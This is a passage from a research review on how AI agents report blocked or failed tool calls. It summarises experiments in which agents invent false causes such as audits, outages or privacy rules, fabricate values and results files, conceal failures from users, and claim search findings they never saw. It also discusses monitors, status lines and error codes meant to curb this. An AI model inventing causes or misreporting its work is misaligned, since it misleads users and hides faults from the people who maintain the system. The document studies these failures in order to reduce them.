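The counts also depend on what qualifies as an invention. The table shows none at level 4, but Rodríguez and colleagues write that the agent was already citing audit restrictions there that its prompt did not contain. They treat this as borderline, but it is plainly an invented cause, so the level 4 figure is too low as a count of invented causes. The level 7 figure may be too high. The agent's simulated screen displayed part of an error code, and Rodríguez and colleagues count its reading of the code as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" as a fabrication. They give the visible text as "ERROR 50..." in one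 place and "ERROR 502: Gateway Ti..." in another. The agent would have had to guess most of the message in the first case but very little in the second.

Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents in four other departments of the bank, including mortgages and fraud. At level 7, all five agents invented obstacles, each in the vocabulary of its own department. They report that the compliance officer was the exception at level 5, but this is doubtful because the paper's appendix quotes it at that level blaming an unresponsive report service that its prompt never mentioned. They suggest that the officer's formal role let it decline honestly, by saying things like "I am not authorised to comment". If the exception held, it would suggest that agents invent fewer causes when they have an acceptable way to give none.

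The experimenters also tested whether the agent would drop an invented cause once it had the information the customer wanted. They inserted the correct balance and payment date into the conversation at different points. At turn 5 of a level 5 session, before the agent had invented anything, it used the figures. At turn 10, after it had invented one obstacle, it acknowledged them but still claimed system problems. In the four remaining trials, where the agent had invented obstacles in two to six turns, it ignored the figures and continued as before. This fits the idea that an agent becomes committed to its story, but each condition had only one trial, and the later insertions also came after a longer argument with the customer. When a simulated customer offered contrary evidence, such as a status page that showed every system working, the agent stopped making explicit technical claims but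 kept to a single vague story that was equally unfounded.

These results all come from one model, GPT-4o, which is now well behind the frontier, and the bank has not released the code or data. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave differently. A more basic limitation is that this agent, unlike one facing an opaque refusal, had a truthful explanation available. It could have said that its rules prevented it from showing the bill, but its instructions prevented it from admitting this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can invent causes to avoid giving the real one, but much weaker evidence about an agent that doesn't know the real one.

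### Whose fault a model says it is

Some invented causes may come from what psychologists call *actor-observer asymmetry*, a tendency to blame one's own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on their faults. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleagues who were waiting blame the driver. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

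The study used 200 accounts of failed tasks, written by GPT-5.1, in which the cause was deliberately ambiguous. In half of them, a person gave an agent a task, and either the person's vague request or the agent's poor work could have caused the failure. In the other half, one agent planned a task and another carried it out. Each model under test read every account twice, once in the role of the agent that had acted and once as an outside auditor. Both times, it had to choose between an internal cause (the acting agent's own mistake) and an external one.

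The table shows the percentage of accounts in which each model chose an external cause, calculated from the answer combinations that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Person and agent: as actor | Person and agent: as auditor | Two agents: as actor | Two agents: as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 6 | 57 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 63 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 4 | 61 | 38 |
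| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 20 | 65 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 8 | 68 | 47 |

Every model blamed outside causes more often when it played the agent that had failed. The gap was 13 to 26 percentage points with two agents, and 4 to 25 points with a person and an agent. The accounts were the same in both roles, so the difference came from the role.

However, when the only other party was a person, all six models mostly blamed the agent, even in the actor's role, and GPT-5.1 did so in 95% of cases. An agent reporting a failure to its user may therefore blame itself. After a refused download, for example, it might apologise for using the wrong address when a company filter had stopped the request. That explanation would be invented too, just like blaming the firewall without evidence.

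The test also has no wrong answers, because the accounts were written to be ambiguous. The honest response would often have been "I can't tell", but the models did not have that option. The results therefore measure how far a model's diagnosis shifts with its role, not how often it would volunteer an unsupported cause if it could leave the question open.

Li and colleagues ran a second test in which each failure did have a known cause. An agent answered questions using documents or database descriptions that a separate search step had found. The cause was external if the search had missed something essential, and internal if the agent had everything it needed and still gave a wrong answer. Some of the answers were correct, and the model had to recognise those too.

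Three openly available models (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6) often gave the wrong diagnosis. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, they were right 44% to 53% of the time. Going by Li and colleagues' counts of each label, a model that always diagnosed a reasoning mistake would have scored 42%. On Spider, where the task is to write database queries, the three models scored 34% to 48%, while a model that called every answer correct would have scored 65%. When Li and colleagues prompted the same models to act first as a defensive worker and then as a critical reviewer, the diagnosis changed in 18% to 53% of cases. Some of that change came from the models following the instruction to be defensive.

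This second test is valuable because it compares a model's stated diagnosis with a cause that the experimenters know. But the models could examine the documents that the search had found, so they had at least some of the evidence they needed. An agent that receives only a 403 error has much less evidence. If these models struggle to tell a missing document from their own mistake, there is little reason to trust their confident diagnosis of a refusal that comes with no explanation.

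### Measurements of other false accounts

Several other tests are similar but score statements other than the agent's explanation of the block. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 288 runs in which the operating system denied access to a file. The agents made up or misreported an answer in 44 runs (15.3%), reached the right answer by another route in 19, and gave no result in the remaining 225 (78.1%). The researchers call these 225 runs honest failures because the agents did not assert a false result. They did not grade the reasons agents gave, so an agent that gave no result and blamed a damaged disk would count as an honest failure, just like one that reported the permission error and stopped.

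They also built a monitor, a second model that watches the agent and corrects it. Its instructions list "error confabulation", in which an agent misreads an error and builds on a wrong premise, as a known failure pattern. However, their results divide the runs only into correct answers, fabricated answers and honest failures, so they don't show how often error confabulation occurred.

Agents can also hide the failure itself. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that conceal everyday obstacles, such as broken tools and inaccessible files, from the user. In one example, an agent claims a download succeeded and returns a made-up file. Such an agent doesn't invent a cause for the failure, because it never admits that anything failed. Counting its false claim as an invented cause would mix two problems that may need different remedies.

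Developers now publish some such tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, includes two evaluations of misleading accounts. The first uses coding tasks and counts false statements in the final message about completed actions, tool access, checks or work still in progress. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second uses a task that would normally require a web search, disables the search tool, and counts final messages that don't acknowledge that search was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

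OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions of both tests on two smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements nearly 8 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, its direct successor, and failed to mention the broken search nearly 16 times as often. GPT-5.6 Luna did each about three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

These large improvements suggest that rates from GPT-4o and Llama 3 could be badly out of date for current models. But the ratios don't show how common the behaviour still is, and OpenAI chose the coding tasks specifically to provoke it. Neither test scores explanations. A model that wrote "I couldn't search because your administrator has disabled web access" would pass the search test because it acknowledged that search was unavailable, even if it had invented the reason.

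The same system card has two evaluations that start immediately after a denial. In one, an automated reviewer has just rejected the model's command. In the other, the model has met a barrier such as an "AccessDenied" error. Both closely resemble a blocked download. OpenAI scores whether the model then tries to get around the barrier, but not how it explains the barrier to the user.

### Why the rates do not combine

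Merging these results into one estimate of how often models invent causes would be a mistake, for reasons the table shows.

| Study | What had happened | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, neutral prompt | A tool returned useless data with a success status | A made-up rule or limit | 1 of 396 replies |
| Singh, safety prompt | The same | The same | 15 of 380 replies |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, longer sessions | Rules blocked the task, and the agent could not admit it | A made-up outside obstacle | 85 of 480 turns |
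| Li and colleagues, two agents | A task failed for an ambiguous reason | An external cause, under forced choice | 13 to 26 points more often as actor |
| Kaynar and colleagues, permission denied | The system declared a refusal | A made-up or wrong answer | 44 of 288 runs |

Only Singh and Rodríguez and colleagues counted invented reasons, and any pooled figure would mostly reflect how long the experimenters let the conversations run. Singh counted one reply per request, while Rodríguez and colleagues counted every turn of a long argument. Their combined total is 101 cases out of 1,256, or about 8%. In the eight longer sessions run by Rodríguez and colleagues, the first invented obstacle came at turn 11. If they had stopped each session after ten turns, the combined rate would have been 16 out of 856, or about 2%, with the same agent and the same prompts.

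The two studies also count different reasons. If an agent blamed a made-up gateway time-out, the banking experiment would count that statement, but Singh's rules would class it as honest. Conversely, Singh's medical cases depend on a prompt about privacy that the banking agent did not have.

None of these experiments combined all three features of the running example: a declared refusal, a cause hidden from the agent but known to the experimenters, and a score for the cause the agent stated.

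It is hard to predict whether agents would do better or worse in this situation than Singh's models did. More than half of the replies from Singh's models treated an empty payload as a result. A refused download leaves no payload to misread, so replies that would have claimed "no records found" must instead give either an honest report or an invented cause. This could push the rate of invented causes well above 0.25%. But a 403 also gives the agent something true and specific to report, the code itself, which may make it less likely to invent a cause.

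The standard name for a 403 is "Forbidden", which many people would paraphrase as "you don't have permission". An agent that tells its user this goes beyond the evidence, because the proxy refused the site and would have done so whatever permissions the user had. This is a smaller mistake than inventing an audit, but it could still lead the user to ask the data site's owner for access they already have.

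## How do error messages and instructions change what models report?

An agent is much more likely to admit that an action failed if the tool's response states that it failed. Giving a model a fixed way to report a failure also works well, while a general reminder to be careful often does little. However, most of this evidence is about models fabricating values rather than inventing causes for a failure.

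### Declared failures and disguised ones

The clearest comparison comes from Sethi and colleagues, who wrote 1,024 test questions about 16 fictional company systems, including banking, staff records and flight status. Each question asks for one exact value that the model can get only from a tool, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The test forces the model to call the tool, which returns something unusable on every attempt. There are eight types of failure, with 128 questions for each. The main model tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger Gemini model sorted its replies into four classes.

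| Label | Example, if the tool returned "#Zx!!" as the balance |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The reply says the value was unreadable and gives no balance |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not able to access account balances" |
| Hedged | The reply gives "#Zx!!" but warns that it may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The reply states a balance of $4,182.30, or gives "#Zx!!" as the balance |

The main analysis covers 688 of the questions. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model could truthfully refuse by saying the tool didn't cover it. Sethi and colleagues add fabrications and unfaithful refusals to get a dishonest rate. The table shows this rate under a neutral prompt and under a "deployment" prompt, which tells the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns. Each figure comes from 86 questions.

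| What the tool returned | Status | Neutral prompt (%) | Deployment prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| A time-out | error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| No data | ok | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| An out-of-date or expired value | ok | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| A corrupted value | ok | 16.3 | 23.3 |
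| A redacted value | ok | 30.2 | 45.3 |

Whether a failure was declared affected dishonesty more than any other factor in the experiment. Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 replies to a declared failure was dishonest, compared with 97 of the 516 replies to an undeclared one.

The 45.3% fabrication rate for redacted values overstates how often the model made up a value. The tool returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, and the rate counts replies that repeated this placeholder ("The balance is [REDACTED]") along with replies that invented an amount ("$4,182.30"). A user will probably realise that the balance is missing when they see the placeholder, but not when they see an invented amount.

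Few of the dishonest replies invented a reason. Under the deployment prompt, 96 of the 97 were fabrications and one blamed a false rule or limit. Under the neutral prompt, there were 58 fabrications and 12 false reasons. The instruction to answer from the tool's value may have pushed the model to give a value rather than refuse. If so, a prompt can reduce one kind of false account while increasing another, and a single dishonesty score would not show this.

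Agents can still fabricate answers when an error message states that an action failed. Kaynar and colleagues' permission errors led to made-up or wrong answers in 15.3% of runs. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) ran a coding agent on each of two Qwen3 models and gave it six tasks in which it had to fetch data, write a results file and test it. When the data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in only seven of 12 runs. In five runs it still wrote a results file, with contents it must have made up.

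These tasks were longer than Sethi and colleagues' single questions, and they required a finished product. An agent may be more likely to fill in missing information when it has to deliver a file than when it has to answer a question. The agents also ran on different models, so the comparison can't show why the results differed.

### Partial data and silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues' test environment, RetryRealistic, causes one chosen fault in each run. Four agents (two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted 30 tasks under nine types of fault, over 2,100 runs. Every task had another route to the right answer. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%.

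Agents fabricated most often when they received partial data, doing so in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, without an error message. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues then changed only the payload of the affected call, to check that the data itself was responsible. Across 27 tasks, agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned a misleading part of the data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, but the smaller Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

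The paper calls this mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or flagging a problem, and then builds its answer on that data. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. This is weaker evidence of silent ingestion than it seems, because an agent could notice the problem and turn to another source without repeating the call.

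They also found fabrication in 20.7% of runs where the agent retried a visibly failing call at most once, compared with 7.0% of runs with three or more retries. But partial data arrives without a visible failure, so those runs fall into the first group almost by definition. The comparison may therefore largely repeat the finding that partial data leads to fabrication. The payload experiment is better evidence for silent ingestion because it kept the tasks, agents and affected calls the same.

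*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured more directly whether agents notice a fault. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking, share trading and messaging, for a total of 1,920 runs. In most runs, one tool call timed out, failed because the tool was missing or a parameter had been renamed, or returned a wrong value in the right format. A wrong value might be a number changed by 20% to 60%, or a list with one item missing. A judge model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the tool's result and the agent's next words and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

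The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error and 58.8% of cases with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to be right. Detection rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of each other, although each error called for a different response. The agents seem to react much more to error messages than to odd data.

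Kraishan also tried to count the cases where an agent noticed something odd and explained it away, which would have roughly measured how often agents invented causes. But the judge and a human disagreed on this label too often for Kraishan to use it.

### Written reasoning and reminders to be careful

Kaynar and colleagues reran their agents without having them write out their reasoning before acting. The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% to 45.5%), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% because the agents more often gave false answers instead of reporting failure. Fabrication increased for every model and every type of fault, and reached 52% with partial data. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

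Kraishan's results on reasoning appear to show the opposite. The study compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They were no better or worse than the ordinary models at completing the task the way they would have without the fault.

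Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared models that also differ in their training. Kraishan's judge counted only what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and worked around it without saying so would count as having missed it. This might explain why the reasoning models were scored as noticing less even though they adapted more. Silent workarounds would still be a problem for users, who would never learn that anything had gone wrong.

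Reminders to be honest or careful have had mixed results. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It fell from about 15% to 6% on permission errors but went from 38% to 40% on partial data. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result against what they expected. The models detected 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. A reminder to be honest about failures can't help much if the agent hasn't detected the failure.

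### A fixed way to report a failure

Sethi and colleagues found an instruction that worked much better. It makes the model begin its reply with one of two lines:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

Sethi and colleagues describe an instruction that requires the model to write FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value. It lists examples such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. They call it a single sentence, although it is really a short paragraph. Adding it to the deployment prompt cut dishonest replies from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). It corrected 92 replies and made one worse.

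Two other instructions asked the model to verify the tool's output but gave it no status to choose. When one was added to the prompt, 6.54% of replies were still dishonest, and when the other replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, 4.51% were. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models mainly need a named alternative to answering. This is plausible and fits the behaviour of Rodríguez and colleagues' banking agent, which invented obstacles only after its prompt had ruled out other replies. But the successful instruction also lists the kinds of unusable result and makes the model commit to a status before it answers, and either may explain some of the gain.

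Sethi and colleagues checked the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, the software kits with which developers build agents, and found that none specified what a model should do when a tool fails. Adding their instruction to CrewAI's prompt cut the rate of dishonest replies from 28.29% to 6.09% on eight company systems kept aside for testing. The rate also fell from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents. All three rates remained above the 0.87% under Sethi and colleagues' own prompt.

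A program can also read the status line and warn the user or stop the task. More than 99.6% of replies marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of replies without a status line were fabrications. However, every tool in this benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect status score. The results therefore can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

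Sethi and colleagues saw replies that had a correct FAILED status line but gave a false reason for the failure. For example, a model might write FAILED and then say that bank policy prevents it from sharing balances, when the tool had returned corrupted text. A program that checked only the status line would count this reply as honest.

Developers could add a second line for the cause, with a choice between "stated by the tool", "my inference" and "unknown". The "unknown" option would give the model an acceptable way to leave the cause open. But asking for a cause might also encourage guessing, because the model may supply one even without evidence. The format would need testing before anyone relied on it.

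Woo and colleagues put the instruction in a note that their software adds to the conversation after a failed call, rather than in the system prompt. The note repeats the call and its error text. For errors the software classes as permanent, the note also includes instructions not to expect a retry to work and to inform the user. With this note, the coding agent reported the access problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a made-up results file. The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from one agent and six tasks.

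Where the note appears can matter as much as its wording. In a separate test with errors the agent couldn't fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped and informed the user in 95% of cases without any note. The rate was 2% when the software removed the failed call and put the note in the user's earlier message, and 100% when it kept the failed call and added the same note as a new message.

Such a note can also be wrong, because the software has to infer the type of failure from words such as "Forbidden". On new errors from another benchmark, it gave the right guidance for 29.8%, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. An agent given the wrong guidance could repeat a false diagnosis to its user without having invented it.

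### Making silent failures visible

If models are more honest about declared failures, developers could try to turn silent failures into declared ones. Sethi and colleagues leave this for future work, but two other teams have tried versions of it.

Search tools usually return their closest matches even when nothing in the index answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted the passages that answered 557 questions, then compared how agents behaved when the search tool returned irrelevant results and when it returned a short refusal. On average, the refusal raised the share of replies such as "I don't know" from 23% to 97% for two Qwen3 models, and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

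Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable models in the test, barely changed their behavior. Their share of such replies rose from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they mostly answered from memory, and they were right without any supporting passage in 39% of cases. Answering from memory isn't dishonest if the agent tells the user that its search found nothing. The scoring recorded only whether the answer was correct, wrong or withheld, so it doesn't show whether the models told users this.

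Search-R1 is a smaller model trained specifically to search. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. In one example, it wrote "I found out that" after four refusals in a row. Its training had rewarded exact answers but never "unknown".

The wording of the refusal also affected how often Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models tested with every version, replied "I don't know". They did so about 70% of the time after a bare marker, about 76% when the message explained that the index might not contain the answer, and 89% when it also suggested a new search or answering "unknown". With a warning above the irrelevant results, the rate was 24%, compared with 21% for the results alone. The explanation is a good example for other tools, because "may not contain" conveys how uncertain the cause is.

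These figures assume that the tool can detect its own failures, which the experimenters arranged. Real tools need a way to do this. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a detector that learns from successful runs what normal results look like, such as prices always being positive. When a result breaks a pattern, the detector adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could try. This raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The list of tools accounted for the gain, and more detail about the fault made no detectable difference. An agent may therefore need little detail about a fault to work around it, but its user may still need to know what went wrong.

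Kaynar and colleagues' monitor checks for failures later, in the agent's final answer. It recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows that the agent retrieved, and it rejects the answer if none of the answer's main values appears in any tool's output. If the answer contains no value to check, it prompts the agent to restate the result. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checks whether the agent has answered the right question. This model also monitors the run and can give advice once an error appears. If the monitor rejects an answer, the agent may revise it once.

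The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It helped least when data was partial, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows matches those rows, so the checks find nothing wrong. In 224 of 324 partial-data runs, no error appeared and the monitor never acted.

Checking causes in this way would be harder. A program can search the tools' outputs for "32,000", but evidence for a network filter may be spread over several refusals that never mention a filter. A model would have to judge whether the evidence was strong enough, and it might reject correct explanations. An early version of the monitor, which only asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

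### Admitting a failure and explaining it

These studies show that telling a model that an action failed helps it report the failure, but not that the model will be honest about a cause it hasn't been told.

In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, both types of declared failure came with a rough cause, either a server error or a time-out, so the model could give an honest explanation by repeating it. An agent that receives only a 403 error has no such explanation to repeat. The scoring could also count an invented technical cause, such as "the server is down for maintenance", as honest.

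*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of customer-service assistants, includes one direct example of a hidden cause. A simulated customer asked why an error had happened, and the tool's result confirmed the error but did not explain it. Of 20 models, 17 told the customer that they could not see a cause and passed the question to a manager. Gemini 3.8 Flash said that the error had happened "during an update", which no tool result supported. The overall result is encouraging for recent models, but it comes from only one conversation. The customer also asked for the reason directly, and models may be more careful when asked for a reason than when they volunteer one.

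An agent can also mislead its user by following an error message too closely. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models on 168 failed calls, changing only the error text. One version was "Operation failed." Others gave the true cause, with or without a suggested next step. The table shows how often the models completed the task when something other than their own call caused the failure.

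| Failure | "Operation failed." (%) | Cause stated (%) | Cause and a named tool to call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 |

Stating the cause raised the completion rate when a login had expired but lowered it when the models hit a rate limit. When the message was vague, the models often retried and succeeded, but when it mentioned a rate limit, they usually stopped. Stopping may be the more responsible choice, so a higher completion rate doesn't always mean the message was better.

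Some messages suggested a terminal command that the agent could not run. For an expired login, adding such a command cut GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 75% to 6%. In 48 of its 68 unsuccessful runs, it left the repair to the user, often by asking them to sign in or reconnect, although it had a login tool and the details it needed. The agent had not invented the cause, but it gave the user an unnecessary task.

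Xu and Wu did not score the models' statements about the cause. Their published outputs include 1,080 runs in which an expired login, a missing permission or a rate limit stopped the call and the model received only the message "Operation failed." The true cause is recorded for each run, so counting the invented causes in the models' final messages would provide some of the missing evidence without a new experiment.

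### Codes for causes and for withheld reasons

Including a *typed error code*, a label from a fixed list that software can read without interpreting a sentence, can reduce guessing. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) examined 21 failures from ten servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Machine-readable fields showed that the call had failed in 18 cases but never gave a specific cause, while the accompanying text gave one in 19. Xu and Wu likewise found a cause in nearly all of the 3,001 error messages they collected from 150 popular servers. Such servers often explain their failures, but they do so in prose, and a proxy elsewhere on the network may give no explanation.

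Several designs would tell the agent why an action was blocked. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) proposes seven error categories, including policy, transport and identity, each with a rule on whether to retry. Under these rules, an agent escalates a policy block to someone with authority but retries after a delay if the cause is a transport fault. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a code for payments to a forbidden merchant. A banking agent that receives it can tell the user that the recipient is not on the approved list, without revealing the bank's other rules.

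In the most closely related test, Mehan found no benefit from giving models a typed code for the cause of a failure. Two small models were asked to choose the best response to each failure. Llama 3.2 made the preferred choice in 42 of 105 decisions without the code and 39 with it, and a very small Qwen model did so in 6 without it and 5 with it. These models are much weaker than those in most current agents, and the test measured which actions they chose, not how they explained failures to a user.

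Fuller explanations have had modest effects on what agents do. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), adding feedback to bare denials reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, and agents found an acceptable way to carry out 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), one small model sent the same faulty request four times even though the refusal named the missing fields.

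Sometimes the blocker won't give its reason, perhaps because a detailed explanation would help an attacker. It could still state that it is withholding the reason. In the running example, the company's proxy might return this illustrative response instead of an empty body:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "blocked_by": "company network proxy",
  "reason": "withheld",
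  "contact": "IT help desk"
}
```

Without guessing at the reason, the agent could then say, "Your company's proxy blocked this download and doesn't share its reasons, but the IT help desk may be able to explain." A separate value, such as "not recorded", could cover cases where the blocker has no reason on file.

A "reason withheld" code has drawbacks. It reveals that a restriction exists, so a server that returns a 404 to hide a resource could not use it. If the proxy sends the same code with every refusal, the code identifies who blocked the request but doesn't distinguish a default rule from a deliberate block. A model might also treat the word "withheld" as a hint and speculate about security investigations. Mehan also points out that software shouldn't automatically trust a server's description of its own error.

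No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a code reduces invented causes. Sethi and colleagues' success with a named failure status suggests it might, because "withheld" would also give the model something definite to report. But their status line is part of the model's own reply, and a code in a tool's response may have less influence on what the model writes.

The code would also have to reach the agent intact. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires the notice of a blocked reply to give the true reason and identify whose reason it is. The paper's own harness did not always meet this requirement. On one route, it reported a model provider's refusal as an empty response and resent the request.

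## What happens when a wrong cause is acted on or remembered?

A false explanation first affects the person who receives it. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's agent for a patient's allergy history, but the records database is broken and returns a null value with a success status. The agent replies that privacy rules prevent it from sharing medical records, much as some of Singh's models did under the safety prompt. The nurse has no reason to try again later, because a privacy rule will still apply in an hour. A nurse who pursues the matter will probably ask the privacy officer, who will find that the nurse already has the right access, while nobody tells the engineers who could repair the database.

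The hospital's technical staff may not notice the fault either. The tool call returned a success status, so it set off no alarm, and the refusal fits a system prompt that tells the agent to protect confidential data. Singh points out that the refusal therefore looks like the result of a policy, which hides the broken call. Other nurses may get the same answer, and a manager who counts refusals could even take a rise in them as a sign that the safety prompt is effective.

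This sequence is an illustration. Singh's runs ended with the agent's reply, so they show that models give such explanations but not how people respond to them.

Some false causes are easier to expose than others. If the agent in the running example blames an expired key, the user will renew the key, try the download again and find that it still fails. If the agent says the data site is down, the user may wait and then check the site in a browser. If the agent wrongly blames a privacy rule, the user has nothing to try, so the mistake could go unchallenged for much longer.

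*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, warns that a fluent but wrong reason can lead users and safety teams to blame the wrong layer of a system. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, recommends examining the whole chain of agent, wrapper code, programming interface and tool. These layers often have different maintainers, each with only some of the information about a fault. A maintainer who receives a misdirected complaint might check one layer, find that it works and close the complaint.

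A complete log doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with the causes marked by experts. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but these figures suggest that an operator can't rely on software to recover the true cause afterwards.

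### What agents do after a refusal

An agent's diagnosis also affects what it does next. An agent that thinks a bare 403 means a temporary outage has a reason to retry the request, while one that suspects a company-wide filter does not. If the first agent is wrong, it wastes the user's time and money on retries that cannot succeed.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how their unannounced restrictions affected agents' performance. They tested 12 pairs of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks in their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, running each task three times under each of three conditions. The first condition had no restrictions, and the second removed administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to 205 listed domains and the model provider's address.

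Seven tasks had no permitted solution under the strictest condition. The table shows the results for the other 82 tasks, with 2,952 runs in each condition.

| Outcome | No restrictions (%) | No administrator rights (%) | Strictest condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

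The strictest condition lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, but early stops rose by only 0.3 points. About 59% of the additional failures ran out of time, and 37% were wrong solutions. Successful runs also took 13% longer than unrestricted successful runs of the same task by the same pair, and they used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

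Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times under the strictest condition, and the median failed run cost about as much as the median successful one. Across all 89 tasks, the average cost rose for every pair, by 16% to 167%.

These results do not show that agents rarely gave up, because Davidovich and colleagues counted a failed run as an early stop only if its length was in the shortest tenth for that task. If an agent worked for half the available time and then honestly told its user that the network had blocked it, the run would count as a wrong solution. The benchmark checks the machine's final state, not the agent's report.

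Davidovich and colleagues also counted denials in 2,051 runs under the strictest condition for which they had complete evidence. Agents met at least one denial in 675 of them. The 500 runs that met the network block averaged 10.5 network denials each, while the 283 runs that met a privilege limit averaged 1.4 denials of that type.

This difference may exist because the tasks needed the network more often than they needed special privileges. The error messages could also have contributed, since "operation not permitted" is more informative than a bare 403. A single installation command may contact several addresses or retry a request automatically, so ten denials could come from fewer than ten decisions by the agent. Five tasks accounted for half of all the denials, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run.

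In the 32 solvable tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, failed runs had 2.7 times as many denials as successful ones. The agents in those runs may have run out of time because they persisted, or the hardest tasks may have produced both more denials and more failures. Davidovich and colleagues call such links "diagnostic associations, not causes".

Boundary-Bench did not score the agents' diagnoses. An agent that sends ten refused requests may have mistaken a filter for an outage, or it may have correctly suspected a filter and tried other sites in case one was allowed. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents persist after refusals, but it can't show whether false diagnoses are the reason.

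### False accounts in an agent's memory

An agent with a memory can carry a wrong diagnosis into later tasks. If the agent in the running example stores the note "data.example.org is down", it may skip the site next week and repeat the claim to another user. While it skips the site, it doesn't send the requests that could prove the note wrong. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) cites an earlier warning that if an agent wrongly concludes that an approach always fails, it will never test that approach again.

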